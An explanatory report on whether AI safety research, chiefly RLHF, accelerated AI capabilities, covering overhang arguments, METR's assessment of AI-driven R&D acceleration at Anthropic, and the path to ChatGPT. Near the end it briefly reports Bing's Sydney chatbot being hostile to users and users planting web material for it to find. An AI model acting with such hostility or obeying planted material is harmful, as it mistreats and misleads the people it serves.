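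A researcher can choose a project sincerely and carefully and still do harm, or rationalise a project that turns out well. Even if Ngo's history of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic is accurate in every detail, it would not settle whether the world would be safer if their safety researchers had held back. It would still give outsiders a reason to discount a researcher's own assurance that a side effect is negligible.

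This matters for Christiano's calculation, which depends heavily on guesses about $B$, the speed-up that safety work gives to capabilities. If people who want to do a project tend to guess low, their estimates should be raised. But Ngo doesn't say by how much, and a bias that turned a true value of 0.15 into a guess of 0.1 would make little difference.

One critic thought Ngo could not keep the two questions apart. The people Ngo criticises had said that speeding up AI was bad in itself but that other benefits could outweigh the harm, so to show that they had failed by their own standard, Ngo would have to compare the two. Another commenter defended a narrower charge, that they had promised to advance alignment more than capabilities, mostly advanced capabilities, and then justified this by saying it put people who cared about safety in positions of power. Changing the goal like this damages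 their credibility even if the final result is good. The critic answered that, at today's level of capability, alignment may still be further ahead than if the safety community had never existed.

Motives are also hard to infer from results. A commenter told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, had praised a paper that used RLHF to improve text summaries. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had measured how the method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking RLHF work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

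Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (methods for judging AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided), asked Ngo to consider wartime engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that their army will also fight better. Ngo extended the comparison by supposing that the more accurate weapons attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and that young people who hope to prevent war now routinely go to work on targeting. Each engineer may be right that accuracy saves civilians, but in that situation the movement's members can no longer tell who among them is sincere and who has found a respectable reason to build weapons.

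Marks agreed that he was following much the same policy as Christiano had, and said he would abandon it if it had made things worse. He thought everything depended on whether it had, and that Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to zero.

### Fixing faults that companies would fix anyway

A commenter who writes as Raemon made a more direct argument for harm, drawing on the writer Wei Dai. Dai distinguishes legible problems, which companies and politicians can easily see and understand, from illegible ones. A chatbot that insults customers is a legible problem, while a flaw that appears only when a system becomes much more capable than its users might be an illegible one.

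Companies already have a motive to fix legible problems, because those problems drive customers away. Raemon argues that fixing such a problem earlier only shortens the period beforehand, when people could have been working on the illegible ones, without giving anyone more time to benefit from the solution.

Suppose a fault is holding back AI products, companies would fix it in three years, and dangerous AI would arrive four years after the fix. If a safety researcher fixes the fault after one year, dangerous AI arrives in year five instead of year seven. The world has four years with the improved systems in either case, but it loses two years for everything else. If some of that other work can't be hurried, as Soares believes, extra researchers can't make up the loss.

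Raemon thinks that most work on illegible problems might well fail, but that some of it could succeed, and that mapping the dead ends would help later researchers. In contrast, Raemon thinks commercially useful safety work is "probably worse than useless" unless someone has a specific argument to the contrary, for example about overhangs or company culture.

This argument challenges Christiano's estimate of the benefit. If companies would have made the same fix in time, the work may do almost no good, and even a small harmful side effect would outweigh it. But if they would have made the fix soon, the harm is limited too, as with any advance that others were close to making. Raemon's argument is mainly about whether such work is good or bad on balance, and less about how much it matters.

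The argument also assumes that a visible problem will get enough attention in time. A commenter pointed out that Raemon had conflated two levels of visibility. A fault may be obvious enough for a company to want to fix it, yet not obvious enough for governments and companies to agree to pause until it is fixed. The second level is much harder to reach, and if dangerous systems arrive first, an early solution could decide the outcome. The commenter accepted the weaker conclusion that one person's work on a visible problem matters less than it seems because others will join in. On that view, making hidden problems visible is especially valuable.

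People also disagree about what would have happened without the commercially useful safety research. Marks thinks present AI systems could cause a great deal of havoc and mostly don't because they refrain from it, though safeguards also help. He credits some of this to past safety research. A commenter who sided with Raemon replied that without that research, companies could not have released their unsafe models at the same rate, because they would have faced lawsuits, arrests or regulation, leaving them less money to build the next model. If that is right, the research prevented less damage than it seems to have, and it removed an obstacle to further AI progress.

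But the reply works only for faults that stop a release. If customers will buy a model despite a fault, fixing it speeds up progress less and prevents harm that would otherwise continue. Marks also thinks buyers care much more about how intelligent a model is than about how well aligned it is, in which case most faults would do little to hold back a release.

### What restrictions would do to science

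Marks also warned that avoiding questions because they might advance capabilities leads to bad science. He does not think there is a natural boundary between capabilities and alignment, so anyone who studies one will keep running into questions about the other. Researchers who avoid those questions can fail to understand their own results, and those who answer them in secret keep useful findings from other scientists.

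His example was debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes. Suppose a researcher skips RLHF because it could improve products, and then finds that debate makes a model more honest. The improvement might come entirely from the human judgements used in training, which RLHF would also have supplied. The researcher can't tell without first testing RLHF, the simpler method. The objection is weaker when somebody else has already published that test, as often happens now that RLHF is standard, but it applies again to each new method.

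Ngo replied that he does not want to restrict questions either. He wants researchers to focus less on whether a method works in the short term and more on explaining things that puzzle them. He even approves of research on double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows, although he considers it much more relevant to capabilities than other work he praises. He therefore judges research by how deeply and honestly people pursue it. But a curious and honest researcher could still discover something that makes advanced AI arrive sooner, and might do so more often than someone who only refines existing products.

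## The case that the answer depends on the phase of development

Some people think that accidentally speeding up AI did little harm in the early years, or even helped, and only later became harmful. On this view, the number of people who use AI matters less than how long the world has before AI becomes dangerous and what people can do with that time. Paul Christiano defended a version of this view in 2023, in the same discussion where he estimated the side effects of safety research.

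### How an overhang builds up

An overhang builds when one ingredient of AI improves while another lags behind. Suppose chips get cheaper every year but nobody knows how to train a useful model on them. When somebody finds a way to do it, developers can apply it to all the computing power they have accumulated, and capabilities jump. If somebody had found it ten years earlier, the first models would have been weak, and later ones would have improved only as fast as the chips did.

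Investment can also lag behind. In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes Christiano's argument that language model agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) may be weak only because few people have invested in them. Christiano called this neglect "dry tinder", because investment will rise quickly once the incentives do, and developers will then rush to make the easy improvements. He also preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, since spending can rise faster from a lower starting point.

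An accidental advance makes AI better now, but it also removes an easy gain that developers would otherwise have made later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. Christiano thought this cancelled much of the apparent harm of faster progress, though he did not claim that it made faster progress good on balance.

A participant in the Conjecture discussion used two extreme cases to show when the reasoning works. In one, an overhang is the only thing keeping the world from AGI, so closing it brings AGI immediately and leaves no later progress to slow down. In the other, AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, and pressing a button makes five years of research happen instantly, after which capabilities stand still for five years. This brings AGI no closer and gives safety researchers better systems to study in the meantime.

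Real advances fall somewhere between these cases. An advance resembles the button only if somebody would almost certainly have made it anyway and making it early doesn't attract money or lead to further discoveries. The participant doubted that people could often be sure of this and thought the prudent choice was usually to leave the overhang alone.

### A year now for half a year later

Christiano found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous AI only half a year closer. Progress also depends on chips, investment, trained people and working products. Better AI speeds up all of these, but they still take time.

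Suppose that AI would become useful in two years and dangerous in ten, and that an advance brings the useful level forward by a year and the dangerous level forward by half a year. People then have one year instead of two before AI becomes useful, but eight and a half years instead of eight between that point and when it becomes dangerous.

If later time is twice as valuable, the loss and the gain cancel. More generally, let $r$ be the share of the lost time that comes back later, and let $v$ be the value of a later year compared with a year now. Losing a year now is worth it if $r \times v$ is greater than one, and breaks even when

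$$r \times v = 1.$$

If only a quarter of the lost time comes back, later years have to be worth four times as much.

Christiano thought that time is more valuable later, because people invest more in safety and adapt faster when a danger looks close, and because safety research becomes much more useful. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, although he acknowledged that the average difference was smaller.

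The recovered share depends on the kind of advance. Christiano expected it to be high for simple ideas such as RLHF, because developers would find them quickly once they needed them. It should be lower for anything that takes years to reproduce. Suppose a demonstration persuades a company to build a chip factory five years early. Without the demonstration, competitors couldn't make up for the missing factory in a few weeks, so building it early brings dangerous AI closer by more than a simple idea would.

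### When little time is left

The closer dangerous AI is when a speed-up happens, the less time there is to recover the time lost. Suppose a tenth of the lost year is recovered in each following year, up to a maximum of half. If dangerous AI is at least five years away, the recovered fraction $r$ reaches 0.5. If it is two years away, $r$ is only 0.2, and later time has to be worth five times as much as time now to offset the loss. If it is six months away, later time has to be worth twenty times as much.

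But $v$ is likely to fall too, because AI development is already at a late stage. If dangerous AI is a year away, this month and next month are probably about equally useful for preparing. When $v$ is one, a speed-up does no harm only if all the lost time is recovered, so that dangerous AI arrives no sooner.

The value of time might also keep rising steeply until the last few months, for example if only the final generation of AI systems can do much of the safety research. Then $v$ would stay high, and it would make sense to reach those systems early and spend as long as possible with them. This resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly to AGI and then pause. But it works only if something slows progress at the end. The less we can rely on the slowdown that the overhang argument predicts, the more this strategy depends on a deliberate pause.

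Carl Shulman, another researcher whom Ngo quotes, makes a similar argument about pauses. He thinks a pause would achieve much more later, so pausing early may waste whatever willingness to pause exists. Ngo is sceptical of this argument, as he is of other arguments about marginal effects.

### The turn around GPT-3

Christiano thought that faster progress probably went from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3, at the start of the second phase. He imagined that somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by about 2018, but further scaling would have been slower, because developers would already have made the easy improvements and would already be paying for larger training runs. The world would have had more time to respond, and researchers would have done more good safety work.

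This puts the turning point before AI became a mass product. In 2023 Christiano still thought later time was more valuable than present time, but he thought present time was much more valuable than time in the early years. The same accidental advance could therefore have helped in 2015 and done harm in 2023, even if it brought dangerous AI closer by the same amount in both years.

He was unsure about the date. He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide he had been wrong and that faster progress in 2023 had been good. It would have been good if really good safety work could begin only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks, because the safety work of 2023 would then have mattered little compared with later work. But if catastrophic AI was very close in 2023, speeding it up could have done serious harm. Anyone who relies on the turning point therefore needs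 to forecast when dangerous AI will arrive.

Wide availability affects this argument mainly by changing how well people use the time before dangerous AI arrives. Some people welcomed ChatGPT because it alerted the public while there was still time to regulate AI. Critics replied that safety researchers could already use its predecessors and worked in much the same way after its release, while most of the new money went to capabilities. If the critics are right, the release brought dangerous AI closer without making the remaining time much more useful.

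### How far a head start carries

Conjecture claimed that slightly raising an exponential curve early on could bring dangerous AI significantly closer. It illustrated this with a graph, but Rohin Shah pointed out that the supposedly small increase on the graph was worth a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. To cause that increase, one group would have to achieve as much as everyone else combined would in that time.

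Shah was also right that a head start in capability, like the extra investment in Conjecture's earlier example, compounds without saving any more time. This holds for other kinds of growth too. Let $f(C)$ be the speed of progress when capability is at level $C$. An advance that lifts capability from $C_0$ to $C_1$ saves the time the field would have needed to get there:

$$\text{time saved} = \int_{C_0}^{C_1} \frac{dC}{f(C)}.$$

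This formula does not include the date of any later milestone. So if the speed of progress depends only on the level of capability, jumping ahead by one year's progress brings later milestones only one year closer, even if AI speeds up its own development.

That condition can fail in two ways. If chips or other inputs improve independently of the advance, the jump saves less than a year, as in Christiano's example. If the advance speeds up the whole field, for instance by attracting new investors, it can save more than a year. A permanent 1 percent increase in speed saves about 11 days when dangerous AI is three years away and about 36 days when it is ten years away.

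### Fewer days, each perhaps worth more

When AI improves faster, the field needs less time to catch up with any given advance. If capability doubles every $D$ days, an advance that raises it by 10 percent saves

$$D \times \log_2(1.1) \approx 0.1375 \times D \text{ days}.$$

With a doubling time of 207 days, this is about 28 days. With a doubling time of 120 days, it is about 16.

These doubling times are realistic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but the trend for more recent models is closer to 3.5 months. At the faster pace, a 10 percent gain equals about 15 days of progress.

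An estimate of how much sooner an efficiency gain brings later capabilities must also account for growth in computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year, and that developers increase the computation they use for training four- to fivefold a year. A method that makes training 10 percent more efficient equals about 32 days of algorithmic progress. But if capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training computation, that product grows at least twelvefold a year, and the method brings later capabilities forward by at most about 14 days.

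When the doubling time falls from 207 to 120 days, the same 10 percent gain removes fewer days, but it does more harm if each lost day is more than about 1.7 times as valuable as before. This could easily happen if people need a fixed amount of preparation and have to fit it into less time. If dangerous AI is ten doublings away, a 10 percent gain removes about 1.4 percent of the remaining time, whether each doubling takes 207 days or 120. If it is only two doublings away, the same gain removes about 7 percent.

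Faster progress could also make an unpublished method easier for others to rediscover. If the whole field moves 1.7 times as fast, other teams might find it in three and a half months instead of six. But a short lead becomes more important for competition between developers. A two-week lead gives a developer about 5 percent more capability than its rival if capability doubles every 207 days, and about 18 percent more if it doubles every 60 days. Cunningham and colleagues warn that under rapid acceleration even small differences in technical skill could produce large differences in power between companies or countries. An accidental advance that helps only one developer could then matter a great deal, even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

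### Bottlenecks that keep moving

The overhang argument depends on some input limiting progress later. Ngo objects that safety researchers have defended speeding up nearly every input. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed limit is always whatever nobody in AI safety has decided to work on yet. Some people in AI safety have even worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas, and others are considering starting a Europe-wide AI project.

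Chips looked like the most reliable limit because factories take a long time to build. But Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39 percent of real US output growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that an investment firm with roots in AI safety has put $400 million into removing a bottleneck in chip production. He also recalls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have enlarged the overhang.

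Ngo's other objection concerns a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress accelerates dramatically without any new chips. If this can happen, a shortage of chips will not slow AI at the crucial time, and work that people justified as reducing the hardware overhang only brought the singularity closer. In the terms used above, $r$ falls to zero. Ngo doesn't expect a software-only singularity, but he says that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take it seriously, and that they cannot also count on hardware to slow AI progress.

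The objection is strong against a community that defends faster algorithms, more investment and more chips together, but weaker against someone who defends only faster algorithms and has good evidence that chips will remain scarce. Heavy spending shows that companies want to remove the bottleneck, but they may not succeed in time.

Sam Marks of Anthropic defended much of Christiano's record in the comments on Ngo's post, but he wrote that Christiano's overhang arguments seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and credited Ngo's point about software. He still found most of Christiano's other reasons sound.

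### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

Whether anything will slow AI later depends heavily on the research feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Evidence about this loop improved considerably in 2026, though most of it comes from one company. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic put the share, which it calls its R&D Automation Index, at under 1 percent in February. It used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led. The index measures who does the work, so it can rise quickly even if research barely speeds up.

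Anthropic's public statements about speed were more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of its report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report released with the model in September). Anthropic still did not claim a sustained doubling there.

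Outsiders had reason to want these figures checked. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

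METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company and published its results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change.

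The result is less certain than the interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's choices in its analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies'. Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR also said the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

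METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it is very unsure of that figure and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. This fits with Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

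The public cannot check most of this evidence because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. He acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial reason for secrecy. Even so, a leading developer evidently does not believe that its competitors already know everything useful.

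Unreleased models also make it hard for outsiders to tell which phase development is in. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi notes, someone who looks only at public models could still argue that progress has not sped up apart from one jump. A safety researcher deciding whether to publish may therefore overestimate how much time is left.

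### When acceleration sustains itself

AI can speed up research without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. This depends on whether better AI makes discoveries easier more quickly than they become harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

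Their condition is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI on research} \times \text{effect of algorithms on AI} > 1.$$

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. Using the ECI, they estimate the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities at about 6.5. The remaining quantity, the effect of AI on research, then has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

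To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that an advanced model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, since $1.09^{16} \approx 4$. Meeting the 15 percent threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is itself very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

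They also expect the effect per point to be rising. The staff polls that METR reviewed are consistent with that. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they were unaided, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models were at most five ECI points apart, that doubling would meet the 15 percent threshold. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

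METR's finding that progress has doubled does not by itself show that the loop has crossed the threshold, because developers have also increased what they put into research. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Such an increase speeds up progress, but a company cannot repeat it for long. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. AI can progress rapidly without amplifying its own progress, and it can also start amplifying its progress before anyone sees an acceleration.

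An accidental advance is more dangerous if it strengthens the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. An ordinary product improvement makes progress that would have happened anyway arrive a fixed number of days sooner, but a method that makes AI systems better at research speeds up everything that comes after it. This distinction matters especially for automated alignment research, which uses AI to work out how to make AI safe.

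### What could still slow progress

If AI speeds up only some parts of research, the other parts will increasingly limit overall progress. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI cuts one of them to 5 units. The total falls from 100 units to 55, but further improvements to the same process can never bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates and then stalls unless AI can also improve the other process.

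Something like this has already happened in programming. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review time became the limit. AI might learn to review code too, which would move the limit again. Other limits could be harder to remove, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, a lack of good data and AI's weakness at judging which research questions are worth asking.

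Such limits support the overhang argument because, by slowing later progress, they give back part of the time that an early advance takes away. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and said it was not confident in this conclusion. For now, researchers have little basis for assuming that a speed-up today will lead to slower progress later.

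The most visible limit may be local political opposition, which contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If such opposition keeps computing power scarce, developers may have to slow down even though their AI systems could help them go faster. But a safety project that happens to make training need much less computing power would weaken that restraint, because developers could build the same model with fewer data centres.

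## Whether past safety work sped up AI

People who argue that safety research has sped up AI most often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it as a first step towards controlling advanced AI, which they feared, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Critics and defenders agree on most of this history but disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how soon somebody else would have built something similar. Much of the evidence comes from participants who are recalling events years later and have reputations at stake.

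### How RLHF works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, such as points in a game. Many things people want have no such score. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which Christiano wrote with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the score with human judgement. A person compared two short clips of the program's behaviour and chose the better one. The program learned to behave in ways people preferred, using as few comparisons as possible. The method worked even when the people comparing clips knew nothing about the algorithm.

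To get by with few comparisons, the system has to predict judgements that nobody has made yet. It does this with a reward model, a second model that gives each piece of behaviour a score $r$. A standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer behaviour A to behaviour B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

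OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022 and called the result InstructGPT. The training had four steps:

1. People wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of many new prompts, and people ranked them. According to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), they considered whether an answer kept to the constraints in the question, and whether it was toxic, biased or false.
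3. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
4. The language model wrote more answers, the reward model scored them, and OpenAI adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Many older systems had already learned by imitation, so the debate over ChatGPT is mostly about how much the rankings and the reward model add beyond imitation.

### From a 2017 experiment to ChatGPT

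Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the deeper problems with this approach. One is that people may be unable to tell whether an action will have good consequences. He wanted to get the simple version working so that researchers would start on those problems. He considered using simulated human judgements, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that real ones would be more convincing.

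Applying RLHF to language models took longer than Christiano expected. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some team members then applied the method, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

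Another project at OpenAI, WebGPT, let a language model search the internet. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on it when Ngo arrived in 2021. In *What just happened?*, Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, arguing roughly that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time, but did not work on WebGPT, remembers telling everyone involved that this was obviously a bad reason.

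According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training but dropped the unreliable browsing. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after its release, and could not recall a faster-growing consumer internet product.

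### What the InstructGPT comparison measured

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo finds this hard to believe, because OpenAI's tests seemed to show that RLHF was enormously powerful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had also learned by imitation.

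In the famous comparison from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the larger model was plain GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions. It is easy to confuse with another 175-billion-parameter model, which OpenAI trained by imitation and used as a baseline, measuring how often people preferred each of the other models to it. The small model in the famous comparison had learned from both demonstrations and rankings, while GPT-3 had learned from neither, so the result cannot show how much the rankings added.

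Another pair of results gives some support to Christiano's claim that cruder techniques could have fixed many of the obvious faults. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 ± 3 percent of comparisons. When GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers, the figure fell to 71 ± 4 percent. On the scale of the reward formula, changing the prompt cut InstructGPT's lead roughly in half, from about 1.7 points to 0.9.

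Beth Barnes, who founded METR, objects to the comparison for a different reason. According to Ngo, she thinks the small model's win is probably inflated because OpenAI had trained the model to please its labelers, the people who judge the answers, and it may have learned their particular tastes. Ngo first wrote that this did not change his point much, but when a commenter pressed him, he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold difference in size "a long way down".

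Ngo also finds it suspicious that Christiano, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, left this result out of his defence of RLHF. But the result doesn't test the claim Christiano was defending, so leaving it out is weaker evidence of bias than Ngo suggests.

### Whether imitation would have been enough

Two later OpenAI models allow a more direct comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and released the second a few days before ChatGPT. In tests Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. The comparison is still imperfect because OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, so it had already learned something from human ratings. The two models may also have differed in their other training data.

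Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks tests like these miss what mattered commercially. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive or controversial things, and he doubts that OpenAI could easily have written enough sample conversations to prevent this. Another participant in his debate with Christiano suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly but do much more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers, even though they barely affect its average score.

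Habryka and Ngo both cite Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. Sydney was often hostile to users, but the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF began as an outsider's guess. One commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, and users deliberately planted material for it to find. It shows that a chatbot can embarrass its owner, but it differed from other chatbots in too many ways to attribute its behavior to a lack of RLHF.

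Christiano attributes most of ChatGPT's impact to things other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were mainly for developers, and anyone could try it for free. The public also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, so they saw several years of progress at once. On this evidence, RLHF probably made it easier for OpenAI to release a chatbot to millions of people without a scandal, but it is less clear that RLHF made the chatbot popular.

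### What ChatGPT was worth

In early 2023, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He guessed that total AI investment that year would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By these guesses, product success accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that. He considered this share reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

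Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. If every important event received as much credit, including the founding of OpenAI and the release of GPT-3, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. But he later pointed out a flaw in this objection. Independent effects partly cancel, because some raise investment and others lower it. A hundred independent events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only

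$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100 \text{ billion dollars},$$

and not a trillion. Once he understood how broadly Habryka was counting investment, Christiano said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2 to 5 percent. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high, and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. In that case, $10 billion would be a fifth of the total.

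An increase of 2 to 5 percent matters less when investment is already growing fast. If investment grows by 20 percent a year, it would have risen by that much anyway in about six to fourteen weeks. If it doubles every year, it would have done so in less than four weeks. Christiano guessed that the extra money brought AGI one or two weeks closer, and the release as a whole one to four weeks closer. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. He also worried that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once Google and Microsoft were both committed to it.

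These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would come to at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's guess is far lower for his own part in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thinks it sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. (Three-tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.) He called this a wild guess, and said it would put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not the top ten.

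### Who else was close

When ChatGPT appeared, DeepMind and Anthropic had already built similar systems. Irving had led the development of DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic had trained a conversational assistant and used it for research without releasing it. This supports Christiano's view that RLHF was going to happen anyway. He also thinks Schulman's team at OpenAI would have used it, or something equally good, even without the earlier safety work.

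Habryka objected that these were not independent discoveries. Irving and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI, and Schulman was partly motivated by safety. Habryka could find no company focused on capabilities that had started an RLHF programme without drawing on this group. The method had been public since 2017. If published ideas spread as easily as the replaceability argument assumes, some unconnected company should have been using it on language models by 2022. But such a company would also have needed a good enough language model, and few companies had one before then.

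Habryka remembers another test of the replaceability argument. In the two years before ChatGPT, he told people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. Habryka, who acknowledged that he might be misremembering the details, recalls that Christiano thought this unlikely, because if RLHF were so valuable, more people working on capabilities would already have been developing it. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually, and that his team had done so before it was commercially important. If Habryka's memory is right, companies overlooked something valuable for several years, and safety researchers cited that lack of interest as evidence that their work was harmless.

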